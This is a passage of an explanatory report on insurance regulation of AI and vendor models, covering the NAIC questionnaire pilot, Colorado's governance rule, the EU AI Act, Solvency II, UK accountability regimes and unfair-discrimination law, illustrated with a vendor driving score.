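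Version 5.0 has more questions about vendors and opacity than the previous version. New questions cover how the insurer ensures that models that make or recommend decisions are explainable, and how it tests and monitors vendors' models. Exhibit C asks who developed a high-risk model, whether the insurer bought it, and whether the insurer can modify it. Exhibit B also asks whether the people who validate an in-house model are independent of its developers.

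In Exhibit B, regulators ask for the insurer's policy on AI that its outside providers of professional services use, and they list actuarial services first. The insurer therefore has to supervise a consulting actuary's use of a chatbot to draft a reserve report.

The definition of high risk is the weakest point, because the insurer sets the criteria itself. If the insurer in the running case rated the driving score as a moderate risk, an examiner who asked only about high-risk models would not receive the Exhibit C details. The NAIC has partly closed this gap by letting examiners ask for the inventory and an explanation of the risk ratings. The ratings must show the risk before any controls, so an insurer cannot rate the score low-risk merely because an actuary checks it every quarter. But the examiner still has to notice the score in the inventory and question its rating.

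The NAIC also says that the questions create no new requirements for an insurer's AI programme. A company that answers "no" to every question has disclosed a weakness to its regulator, but the regulator must rely on a requirement from another source to establish a legal violation.

### The 12-state pilot and its critics

Twelve states agreed to try the questionnaire on real companies from March to September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Nathan Houdek, Wisconsin's insurance commissioner and chair of the working group, said in August that the states had been meeting almost weekly (NAIC minutes, 2026). Some states added the questions to examinations already planned, while others sent a separate questionnaire. In July, the NAIC (2026) noted that some had not yet sent any questions because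 they were waiting for an examination to begin. Because the states ran the pilot so differently, their results will be hard to compare.

Trade groups objected to the pilot from the start. Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported heavy criticism at the December 2025 meeting. JD Supra's *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup* quotes a joint letter from several groups that described the industry as "significantly concerned about the lack of detail and guidance" on the pilot. The NAIC (2025) minutes of a meeting a few weeks earlier record the groups' specific questions and the regulators' replies.

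David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association asked whether the pilot would be mandatory. Michael Humphreys, then Pennsylvania's commissioner and the group's chair, replied that the NAIC had no power to bind the states. However, Mondaq's *What to Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warns that a participating state could make the pilot compulsory for its insurers.

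Regulators said that an insurer's answers would have the same confidentiality protection as the examination in which a state asks the questions. That is reasonable for a formal examination, but an insurer answering a stand-alone questionnaire would want to know which law protects its list of vendors. By version 5.0, regulators had instructions to cite both their authority to ask and the relevant confidentiality statutes.

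LaCosta Wix of America's Health Insurance Plans asked whether an insurer operating in several states might face several commissioners at once. Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, answered that companies could use the questionnaire to audit themselves, which did not address the problem. Version 5.0 of the questionnaire partly addresses it by letting an insurer point to answers it has given another state, which the new examiner may accept if they are still current. An industry letter commenting on version 2.0 suggested that the NAIC's privacy working group would be a better place for the data questions in Exhibit D. Regulators kept the exhibit, which now includes data on age, gender and race.

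Consumer advocates had the opposite worry. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, asked about a possible model law on AI, which seemed to be missing from the next national meeting's agenda. He believed the omission would delay new consumer rights, particularly the right to review and correct the information insurers use. Humphreys said nobody had decided what to do about a model law and that the pilot might reveal gaps for one to fill. Snyder said the industry saw no need for one. Eric Ellsworth of Checkbook Health asked who is in charge when an AI system issues a decision, and what recourse the consumer has. Humphreys suggested coming back to those questions later.

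The trade groups are right that 50 state insurance departments asking slightly different questions would waste a good deal of money. Their objection about burden is weaker for the model inventory, because an insurer that cannot list its models has a problem even if no regulator asks for the list.

A more serious concern is that a questionnaire may not detect bad governance. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August 2026 that two companies can have the same policy and govern their models very differently. He suggested asking for evidence that controls had changed something, such as a case where a reviewer overrode a model or a limit that the company tightened after accuracy fell. He considered a monitoring dashboard that never leads to action weak evidence. He also said that insurers usually tell him, mostly in conversation, that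 a person is "in the loop", but that he had seen little documentation. Exhibit B includes questions about human involvement and how the company finds and resolves errors, but an examiner would have to request the examples.

### Regulating the vendor

Under the bulletin, regulators reach vendors only through the insurers that buy from them. But Imsirovic pointed out that insurers can find it hard to get contract terms such as testing rights and notice of updates, and that their control over a bought system depends on whether they can see how it behaves, challenge or stop it, and replace it. A small car insurer may be unable to do any of these things when the vendor serves most of its competitors. If many insurers depend on one model, a single flaw affects all of them, and no insurer can see this from its own records.

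The NAIC has a separate group working on third-party data and models. In March 2026 the group discussed revisions to its proposed framework, according to Silverstein's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting*. The proposal includes a registry of vendors. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that the registry is not designed as a licensing system and that insurers would keep their existing duties to investigate and manage their vendors.

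With a registry, regulators would at least know which companies supply scores and how to reach them, and could more easily see how many insurers depend on the same model. Its value in the running case depends on what registration gives regulators access to. If one state's experts could read the vendor's code under a confidentiality agreement and share their findings, dozens of actuaries would no longer have to guess at the same undisclosed details. Florida's hurricane commission does something close to this for storm models. If vendors register only a name and an address, the actuary learns nothing new about the score, and the vendor's sales staff may present registration as official approval.

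There are good reasons to keep the insurer liable, as the registry proposal does. The insurer chose the vendor and profits from the score, and a regulator can fine it or suspend its licence without first proving authority over a software company. The threat of a fine also gives the insurer a reason to bargain for audit rights. Some people would therefore prefer to keep all responsibility on the insurer, but these reasons are a weaker case against inspecting vendors as well, because liability does not give the insurer access to the vendor's code.

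### Reviewing a filed model

A state insurance department examines a company's AI programme from time to time, but it may review a pricing model whenever the insurer files new rates. Some states require the insurer to wait for approval, while others let it start charging the rates at once or soon after filing, and the department can object later.

*Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, a 2020 white paper by an NAIC task force of regulators' actuaries and statisticians, lists information that a state reviewer might request, ranked by importance. The list covers the source of the data, how the insurer chose and tested the variables, and how the model's results become rates. A reviewer can also ask for a rational explanation of why each variable should raise or lower the expected cost. The paper is guidance, so a state can ask for more or less.

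The original list covered GLMs, whose coefficients a reviewer can read one by one. The task force later added an appendix for tree-based models, which have no coefficients. A reviewer can instead ask for the number and depth of the trees, measures of which variables matter most, and plots such as partial dependence curves. These plots have the same weaknesses as other explanation methods.

In the running case, the insurer files a GLM in which the driving score is one row, so a reviewer who looked only at the GLM would see nothing wrong. Under the white paper, a reviewer who finds a score feeding into another model should also find out the vendor's name and the model's version, check whether the department has already accepted it, and obtain the list of variables behind the score. The vendor keeps that list secret, so the actuary in the running case could not supply it. Many filings depend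 on vendors sending such information directly to the department under confidentiality rules. If the vendor did that here, the regulator would know more about the score than the actuary who certified the rates.

Some state insurance departments have no staff who can assess a boosted-tree model. States can ask the NAIC's modelling staff for a technical review, but the state still decides whether to accept the filing. A model is also easier to review if another state has already studied it and the vendor has not changed it since.

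### Colorado: a named role and a signature

A 2021 Colorado statute prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The state's insurance commissioner wrote a binding governance regulation under the statute. The regulation applied only to life insurers when it took effect in November 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* extended it to private car insurers and health benefit plans from 15 October 2025.

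External consumer data, which Colorado calls ECDIS, means information such as credit scores, purchasing habits or court records that supplements or replaces traditional underwriting factors. For car insurers, the definition names telematics data from phones and in-car sensors, and includes risk scores that a third party derives from such data. Colorado's regulation covers a driving score whether it counts as data or as a model, a distinction that can matter a great deal under ASOP No. 56 and TAS 100.

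The framework has 14 parts. The board or one of its committees must oversee it, and senior management is accountable for the strategy. A working group must bring together departments including legal, compliance, underwriting, data science and actuarial. The rest is mostly documentation, and the parts that bear most directly on a driving score are these:

| Requirement | What the car insurer must document | Who might be responsible |
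|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Each data source and model in use, with its version, purpose and outputs | Head of pricing systems |
| Changes | Any material change to the inventory, and the reason | Head of pricing systems |
| Discrimination testing | Method, assumptions, results and steps taken to correct unfair outcomes | Chief actuary |
| Monitoring | The model's performance over time, including drift | Pricing actuary |
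| Vendors | How the insurer selected the vendor, and the intended use of the score | Procurement director |
| Complaints | How the insurer answers a driver who asks about the score | Head of customer service |

(The regulation sets the requirements in the first two columns. The roles in the third are invented.)

The testing requirement covers racial discrimination and relies on methods that the Division sets separately, including a draft testing rule. The complaints requirement may be the hardest to meet with a secret score. After an adverse decision, the insurer must give the customer the information needed to take "meaningful action". A driver in the worst band would want to know what to change, but the insurer has only the score. It could pass on the vendor's reasons, but these might differ the next time the vendor ran its explanation software.

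An insurer that uses a vendor's model must still meet every requirement and produce any documents the Division considers necessary. The vendor may send them directly to the Division on the insurer's behalf, so protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold them. If the vendor still refuses, the insurer is out of compliance.

Car insurers already using external data had to submit a progress report by 1 December 2025. A compliance report was due on 1 July 2026 and is due every year after that. It must give the title and qualifications of each person responsible for ensuring compliance, and which requirements that person is responsible for, but it may omit names. An officer signs the report, attesting that the company complies with the regulation. If the insurer cannot attest to this, it must send the Division a corrective action plan.

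Allowing a corrective action plan makes the signature more useful. An officer can use the plan to admit that the vendor has not yet supplied its test results, and would otherwise be tempted to certify compliance without being sure of it. The list of responsible people also makes it harder for departments to overlook a problem because each thinks another is handling it. If the pricing team assumed that procurement was tracking new versions of the score, and procurement assumed that the pricing team was, someone filling in the form should notice.

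The officer, however, attests only to the company's compliance with the regulation, and could truthfully sign for a complete inventory and a careful monitoring process even if the score itself was wrong about thousands of drivers. The report is limited to ten pages, excluding one of its 14 parts, so the Division must request the underlying documents to judge their quality. The regulation sets no separate penalty for the officer who signs. Its sanctions are those already in Colorado's insurance laws, including civil penalties, orders to stop and the suspension of a licence.

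Health insurers have an extra duty that is closer to professional sign-off. When a model informs a decision to deny or reduce care that a patient has requested in advance or is already receiving, the regulation requires a health care provider acting for the insurer to be ultimately responsible for that decision. The officer's attestation, by contrast, covers the company as a whole. Car insurance has no equivalent duty, and nobody takes personal responsibility for a particular driver's price, partly because an insurer may quote thousands of prices an hour. Even in health insurance, a doctor who approves hundreds of recommended denials a day would find it easier to comply with the regulation's wording than to fulfill its purpose.

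An insurer that uses no external consumer data needs no framework, but an officer must attest every year that it uses none. This requires knowing what data goes into vendors' products. An insurer that buys a fraud detection service without asking could easily sign a false statement.

### New state rules and federal pre-emption

California's insurance department is still gathering information by asking insurers about their use of AI, inviting public comment and planning a workshop, as Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported in mid-November. The state has also finalised solvency rules that require insurers to assess how AI, climate and cyber risks could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). In car insurance, California has long restricted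 pricing more directly. Insurers may use a tracking device to verify how far a customer drives, but not to price braking or speed, so the state would bar the driving score in the running case without reviewing its accuracy.

*Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a December proposal that would go further than the state's bulletin. It would require insurers to test their AI on an ongoing basis and to have a way of halting unauthorised actions by AI. The second requirement suits AI agents that can pay a claim or change a policy. For a model that only produces a score, the equivalent would be a way to return quickly to the old rating table.

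In December 2025, however, President Trump warned states against regulating AI and ordered the Justice Department to challenge their laws in court. Levy (2026), in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, found six months later that states were increasingly passing such rules while Congress had stalled. Rozen and Shepardson (2026), in *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*, reported that earlier in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House had released a draft bill that would bar states from regulating the development of AI.

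Neither step removes the state insurance rules, because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order and a draft bill has no legal effect. Insurance also has unusual protection under the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, which prevents a federal statute from overriding a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. If Congress banned state AI laws without mentioning insurance, Colorado could argue that its regulation survives. Congress could remove this protection by stating in the new law that the ban applies to insurance.

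A federal law aimed at state AI rules might not affect the ordinary ban on unfairly discriminatory rates, which does not mention AI and applies equally to a GLM and a neural network. Colorado's regulation would be more exposed because it is more clearly about algorithms, though it still governs how insurers treat their customers. A registry of vendors would be the most exposed, because a software company that sells scores does not itself insure anyone, and a court might decide that regulating it is not regulating the business of insurance.

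### Who answers for the driving score

Suppose the insurer in the running case sells car insurance in Colorado and in a state that has adopted the Model Bulletin. The insurer, the vendor and the actuary then have different duties over the same score:

| | Insurer | Vendor | Actuary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the score | Investigate the vendor; record the score and its version | Whatever the contract requires | Make a reasonable attempt to understand the model; test its output |
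| When the regulator asks | Produce the documents, including the vendor's | Cooperate if the contract requires it | Answer questions about the filing |
| Signature | An officer attests that the company complies (Colorado) | None | Certifies the rates |
| If something goes wrong | Fines, orders, refunds or loss of licence | Lost business or a claim for breach of contract | A complaint to the profession; damage to reputation |

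An insurer's duties do not change when its actuary leaves. If the actuary resigns in June, the insurer must find someone else to monitor the score and list the new person's title and qualifications in its next Colorado report. The actuary is still professionally responsible for the certification they signed in March, but not for what the insurer does with the score afterwards.

An insurer with a model programme and a full inventory can also comply with its rules while an actuary breaks a professional standard by certifying the rates without reading any of the test results. Conversely, an actuary may test the score thoroughly and disclose every limitation to a company that keeps no inventory and whose board has never discussed AI. In Colorado that company would be breaking the regulation, however good the actuary's work was.

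A vendor's model update can affect the duties of the insurer, the actuary and the vendor. Suppose the vendor retrains its model without telling anyone, and more drivers land in the worst band. The insurer is now using a version that its inventory does not list. It may also be charging rates that no longer match its filing, since states generally treat the scoring model as part of the filed rating plan. The actuary, who certified rates based on the earlier version, has done nothing wrong so far but must reconsider the certification on learning of the change. The vendor has broken its contract only if the contract requires notice of updates.

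The actuary can ask for that clause but usually can't insist on it. Neither the Model Bulletin nor Colorado's regulation gives an actuary a veto over vendor contracts, though Colorado requires the governance group to include actuarial staff. If management buys the score without the clause, the actuary can still refuse to certify the rates. Management can then drop the score or look for another actuary to certify them.

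## How do European and UK supervisors assign responsibility?

EU and UK supervisors have written no special rules for AI in car insurance. Insurers already had to put named people in charge of certain jobs, and recent guidance explains how those people should handle AI. But in the EU, the AI Act will soon give new duties to insurers that use AI to price life and health insurance, and to the vendors that supply the AI.

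### The EU opinion on AI governance

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) coordinates the national authorities that supervise EU insurers. On 6 August 2025 it published its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025), addressed to those authorities rather than to insurers. In it, EIOPA interpreted existing rules, including Solvency II, the EU's main insurance law, and created no new ones, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025). A supervisor who objects to an insurer's use of AI must therefore find a breach of one of those existing laws.

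The Opinion covers AI that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk, which includes car insurance pricing. EIOPA expects an insurer to assess the risk of each system first, considering the number of customers affected, the sensitivity of the data and the system's autonomy, and then choose controls to match. A tool that sorts incoming post would need little attention. An insurer could hardly call the driving score low-risk, because it affects thousands of people, uses records of how and when they drive, and helps set the price of cover that the law makes them buy.

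EIOPA says insurers should be able to explain a system's results in a way that suits the audience. A supervisor or auditor may need a full technical account, while a customer needs the main reasons in plain language. If a model is too complex to explain fully, an insurer can compensate with other measures, such as closer human oversight or limits on what the model may do. EIOPA is therefore more lenient than the UK's TAS 100, which requires actuaries to understand the model.

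Responsibility for human oversight starts with the board, which answers for the insurer's use of AI as a whole. Compliance, audit and actuarial staff each check the AI systems in their own area. An insurer may appoint an AI officer or committee but does not have to.

An insurer is responsible for the AI it uses, whether it built or bought the system. When a vendor withholds details as trade secrets, the insurer should seek assurance in other ways, such as contract terms, audits and checks before purchase. US regulators ask for much the same in the NAIC's bulletin, and small European insurers have no more bargaining power with vendors than small US insurers.

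EIOPA also annexed an example of the records an insurer might keep about a model, such as its purpose, data, technical choices and performance. Burning Cost (2026), a UK blog on insurance pricing, calls this the closest any regulator has come to a worked example for AI in non-life pricing. It argues that UK teams should read the annex despite Brexit, because many of the largest belong to groups that also operate in the EU and will probably apply one standard everywhere. An insurer could fill in such a template for its own GLM in an afternoon, but for the driving score it would have to leave obvious gaps in the data and design sections, which an examiner would see immediately.

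### Life and health pricing under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses, which includes AI for assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car insurance. The Act defines AI by a system's capacity to infer from its inputs how to produce an output. Lawyers can argue either way about whether a GLM meets that definition, but there is little doubt that a neural network does.

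Suppose a life insurer buys a system that uses fitness-tracker data to score the risk of death. The vendor is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name, and the insurer is the deployer because it uses the system.

| | Provider (the vendor) | Deployer (the life insurer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Assess how the system could affect customers' fundamental rights |
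| Information | Give deployers instructions covering purpose, accuracy and known limitations | Tell customers that it uses the system |
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign trained people with the authority to intervene |
| In operation | Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months |

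The instructions would cover many of the questions that the US actuary had to ask the driving-score vendor. That vendor can refuse to answer, but a provider of a high-risk system that refused would be breaking the law, although the insurer still has no right to the code.

Someone at the provider must also sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act, giving their name and position. Like the officer's attestation in Colorado, the declaration covers only compliance with a set of rules.

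An insurer that deploys a system becomes its provider if it sells the system under its own name, modifies it substantially, or gives it a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the vendor had designed the fitness score to coach runners and the insurer used it to price life cover, the insurer would take on the provider's duties for a model whose inner workings it had never seen. Companies that break these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

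The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as insurance pricing. The change came into force only days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

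Older systems may be exempt for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes how the new law clarifies this grace period. A vendor could launch a score in November 2027 and sell the same version for years without complying. Many vendors retrain their models every few months. If retraining on new data does not count as a significant design change, a model could stay exempt even after all its original weights have been replaced.

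Critics objected to the delay when the European Commission proposed it in November 2025. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that under the wider package people could pay more for insurance "based on predicted health status" without knowing it. This slightly overstates the gap, since data protection law and Solvency II still apply. But neither requires a vendor to give customers a list of the model's known limitations, and the duty to do so has been postponed by 16 months.

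### The actuarial function under Solvency II

Every insurer under Solvency II must have an actuarial function, meaning a person or team with a set list of tasks, and must tell its supervisor who is responsible for it. Most of the tasks concern technical provisions, the EU's term for reserves. Under Article 48 of the directive, the function must:

- coordinate the calculation of the reserves and ensure that the methods, models and assumptions are appropriate;
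- assess whether the data are good enough, and compare past estimates with what happened;
- tell the board how reliable and adequate the reserves are;
- give an opinion on the overall underwriting policy and on the reinsurance arrangements;
- contribute to risk management, including the modelling behind the insurer's capital requirement.

The function reports to the board in writing at least once a year, and must identify any deficiencies and recommend how to fix them.

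The duty to ensure that reserving models are appropriate also applies to models that someone else built. If a UK or German insurer reserved with a vendor's neural network, the head of the actuarial function would have to judge whether the network was appropriate or report that it was not. An insurer's own capital model needs the supervisor's approval, and Article 126 states that buying a model or data from a third party does not excuse the insurer from any of the tests. These rules have no equivalent of the reasonable attempt that satisfies ASOP No. 56.

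The actuarial function has much lighter duties on pricing. Its opinion on underwriting policy covers matters such as whether premiums will be enough to pay claims and expenses, but the law does not require it to approve individual rating factors. It could truthfully report that premiums were sufficient in total even if young drivers paid far too little and others made up the difference. Solvency II exists mainly to keep insurers able to pay, so errors in an individual driver's score fall largely outside the function's duties.

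The head of the actuarial function does not have to be a qualified actuary. The law requires knowledge of actuarial and financial mathematics and relevant experience. AAE (2025), the response of Europe's umbrella body for actuarial associations to EIOPA's Opinion, stresses that actuaries bring education, codes of conduct and disciplinary oversight to AI governance. The AAE has an interest in making this argument, but its point about discipline is sound, if limited. A data scientist who runs the function without belonging to a professional body can lose the job but cannot face a complaint to such a body.

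### Senior managers and the Consumer Duty in the UK

After leaving the EU, the UK kept a very similar list of actuarial tasks, and it has a stronger system for making named people responsible for them. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered insurers since December 2018, the people who run the main parts of a firm need a regulator's approval before they start, and each has a statement of responsibilities. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees insurers' solvency, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers.

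The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that no senior manager has a prescribed responsibility for AI, so firms must work out who answers for it. According to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, the regulators consulted on creating a role for AI, firms replied that the existing structure was enough, and the regulators agreed. The senior manager responsible for an area of work is therefore also responsible for the AI used in it.

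This stops the head of underwriting from blaming an AI manager. It works less well for a tool like the driving score. In a UK insurer, the chief underwriting officer might answer for prices, the chief actuary for the advice on them, and the chief operations officer for the vendor's software and contract. If the vendor retrains its model without notice and prices go wrong, each of the three could point to another's statement of responsibilities. A firm can avoid this by including responsibility for the score in one of those statements.

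The regulator can punish a senior manager personally if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that area at the time, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Penalties include fines, public censure and a ban from the industry. The manager does not need to know how boosted trees work. Reasonable steps for the driving score would probably include asking for the validation results, making sure someone watches for drift, and acting when complaints rise. A manager who could produce the actuary's test report and minutes of a meeting that discussed it would have a decent defence, so senior managers benefit personally from good actuarial documentation.

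The rule the firm is most likely to break is the Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in July 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Faegre Drinker (2025) links the Duty to AI through the requirements to act in good faith and avoid foreseeable harm. Prices must also represent fair value, and firms must monitor the outcomes for different groups of customers. The Duty allows a firm to charge risky drivers more, but the firm would breach it by continuing to charge careful drivers more after learning from complaints that the score treats bus passengers as drivers.

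Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay compensation. In a 2024 update, summarised in Mondaq's *The FCA's AI Update*, the FCA named the service as one route to redress for harm from AI. The customer needs to show that the insurer treated them unfairly, but doesn't need to show how the model went wrong.

### The FCA's October 2026 paper

The FCA has long declined to write rules specifically for AI, and firms have found it hard to tell how the existing rules apply. In January 2026 a House of Commons committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year. The same month, the FCA launched the Mills Review to study AI in retail finance. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the review left the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged, but the law firm expected clarification on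 how they apply to autonomous AI.

The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October and updated it on 1 December. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, its talks with industry and the schemes in which it lets firms test AI. The guidance concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

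That warning matters because the FCA generally has no authority over the vendors. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in the latest survey by the Bank of England and the FCA (Actuarial Post, *TPR urges schemes to embrace AI opportunities responsibly*). After talking to about 140 firms during 2025, the FCA said firms found it challenging to check whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks (MLex, *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*, 2026). In its response to the *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the lobby group TheCityUK had asked for clarity because its members were unsure how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply when an unregulated technology company supplies the AI.

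Lawyers disagree about how much the paper helps. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Others, in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, predict supervision and enforcement over problems that the FCA found at more than 200 firms. They can both be right, because the paper's examples are not binding but make it harder for a manager to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Following the examples gives a senior manager no guaranteed defence, and a firm does not break a rule just by ignoring them. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in late November the FCA reminded firms using agentic AI, which can act by itself, that the business and its senior managers keep their regulatory obligations.

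### Pension trustees

The trustees who answer for decisions in UK workplace pensions are often not finance professionals. They run the scheme, hire an actuary and other advisers, and may outsource daily administration. When the Pensions Regulator published an AI plan in May 2026, it said in *TPR clarifies expectations for responsible use of AI in workplace pensions* that trustees and scheme managers remain accountable whether or not AI supports their decisions.

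The Pensions Regulator followed with fuller guidance on 29 October, based on seven principles that Tapper (2026) reprints in *The Pensions Regulator takes on artificial intelligence with its own*. Trustees remain accountable "including where work is outsourced", should keep AI under review throughout its use, and should be able to explain decisions it informs. They do not need to be experts, but they must know where the scheme uses AI and ask enough questions to challenge providers. The regulator presents these expectations as an application of existing duties.

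Pension schemes may find it hardest to know where AI is being used. Chris Varley of the consultancy Hymans Robertson, in Actuarial Post's *The Pension Regulator's AI plan*, suspects that many pension funds already use AI without having decided to, because it arrived inside an administrator's fraud checks or a member website. A survey of 61 defined benefit schemes by Aon, another consultancy, supports this. It found that 61% did not know how their advisers use AI, and 73% had not specifically assessed their providers' AI governance. The sample is small and Aon sells advice on such matters, but the schemes had little reason to exaggerate these answers. Paul McGlone, an Aon partner, said in Actuarial Post's *Responses to TPRs AI guidance* that no scheme can yet say it does everything the regulator's guidance suggests.

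The scheme actuary is one of the trustees' advisers. If the actuary uses a machine learning model to project death rates, the trustees are relying on that model too. They can reasonably ask what the model is, why the actuary prefers it to the usual tables, and how much the scheme's deficit would change if the model were wrong.

### Names, knowledge and sanctions

| Rule | Who is named | What that person must know | Sanction |
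|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II | Head of the actuarial function | Actuarial mathematics; whether the reserving models are appropriate | Mostly on the insurer; the supervisor can challenge the person's fitness for the role |
| AI Act (life and health pricing, from December 2027) | The provider's signatory; the deployer's overseers | Overseers: what the system can and cannot do | Fines on the company |
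| Senior managers regime | The senior manager for the area | Enough to take reasonable steps | Fine, censure or ban for the individual |
| Consumer Duty | Nobody; the firm owes the duty | How customers fare | Fines on the firm; compensation |
| Pensions law | The trustees | Enough to question providers | Fines of up to £5,000 for an individual trustee and £50,000 for a company; removal |

UK senior managers face heavier personal penalties than actuaries, and can lose their careers over a model they were never required to understand. TAS 100 does require actuaries to understand the model, but their main risk is professional discipline. A UK insurer's chief actuary who is a member of the IFoA is subject to both regimes, and so has the strongest reason of anyone in these systems to refuse a score that the vendor will not explain. Colorado's attesting officer must make some statement about AI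 every year, which a UK senior manager does not have to do.

Outside life and health insurance, vendors still owe supervisors very little, but EU data protection law may reach some of them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision about a person if the lender who receives it draws heavily on it. The scoring company then owes that person an explanation of the logic involved. In 2025 the court added that a company cannot refuse simply by citing trade secrets, and must let a court or regulator weigh them against the person's rights. A driving-score vendor could argue that a 30% increase in a car premium is less serious than a refused loan, and no ruling settles that. Even if the driver won, the explanation would go to the driver, and the actuary pricing with the score would still depend on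 the contract to get one.

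## When is an accurate price unfairly discriminatory?

The US actuary in the running case must certify that the rates are not unfairly discriminatory. Under the traditional definition, the actuary mainly has to show that differences in price match differences in cost. Under some newer definitions, a score that predicts claims well can still be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic covered by anti-discrimination law, such as race or religion.

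### The cost-based rule

Colorado's version of the traditional rule, C.R.S. Section 10-4-403, is typical. Rates are excessive if they are likely to produce an unreasonably high profit in the long run, and inadequate if they are clearly too low to cover projected losses and expenses. They are unfairly discriminatory if, allowing for practical limits, price differences do not fairly reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. The Maine Legislature enacted the same definition.

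The actuary Kudakwashe Chibanda (2022), in *Defining Discrimination in Insurance*, gives the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars without evidence that they cost more to insure. That insurer breaks the rule against unfair discrimination even if people of every race are equally likely to own a red car. An insurer complies if it charges young drivers double because they cost twice as much to insure.

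In this rule, "discriminate" means to distinguish between risks and doesn't imply prejudice. Chibanda traces the wording to model legislation that the NAIC drafted after the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, almost 20 years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Neither the 1945 Act nor the NAIC's 1947 model law on unfair trade practices barred insurers from using race to set prices, so an insurer could in principle have defended a racial surcharge with claims data. Some states now ban the use of race in car insurance rating, while others restrict it only in decisions such as whether to issue or cancel a policy.

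The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), or ASOP No. 12, rests on the same idea. It treats rates as equitable, or fair, if the differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost. The actuary should choose characteristics that are related to expected outcomes, and a correlation is enough, even if the characteristic has not been shown to cause claims. The driving score easily passes that test. It does less well on objectivity, because ASOP No. 12 also calls for characteristics based on facts that are readily verifiable and hard to manipulate. The actuary cannot recalculate the score, and a driver may be able to manipulate it by leaving the phone at home on riskier trips.

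The Board's main reason for tying price to cost is adverse selection, in which customers use what they know about their own risk to the insurer's disadvantage. If everyone pays the same, low-risk customers find the cover poor value and buy less of it, leaving the insurer with high-risk customers who pay too little. The Board cites the failure of the nineteenth-century assessment societies, which sold life insurance at prices that did not vary with age.

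Under ASOP No. 12, actuaries should consider whether the law limits their choice of characteristics, but the standard has no separate guidance on protected groups. In 2023 the Actuarial Standards Board approved a draft revision, also titled *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, which would add such guidance. Actuaries would have to understand how the law defines protected classes and treats unintended bias, and should consider the potential for such bias "as appropriate". They would also need a rational explanation of why a characteristic relates to the risk, but would still not have to prove that it causes the risk. The Board was still working on the revision in 2025, so the 2005 text remains in force.

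### Judging a price by its effects

Disparate impact is a doctrine from employment law, and it concerns the effects of a practice on protected groups, whatever the intention behind it. In the 1971 case that established it, Duke Power required a high school diploma and tests for its better-paid jobs, although the jobs did not need them and Black applicants were far less likely to qualify. Chibanda describes three steps in a claim:

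1. The plaintiff shows that a practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary for a legitimate, non-discriminatory purpose.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve that purpose without the effect.

The second step would probably favour the insurer in the case of the driving score, since predicting claims is a legitimate purpose. The third step would be harder for the insurer. If a score without night driving predicted claims almost as well and led to much lower premiums for one racial group, the insurer would have to explain why it did not use that score. An actuary who has only the vendor's finished score cannot test the alternative.

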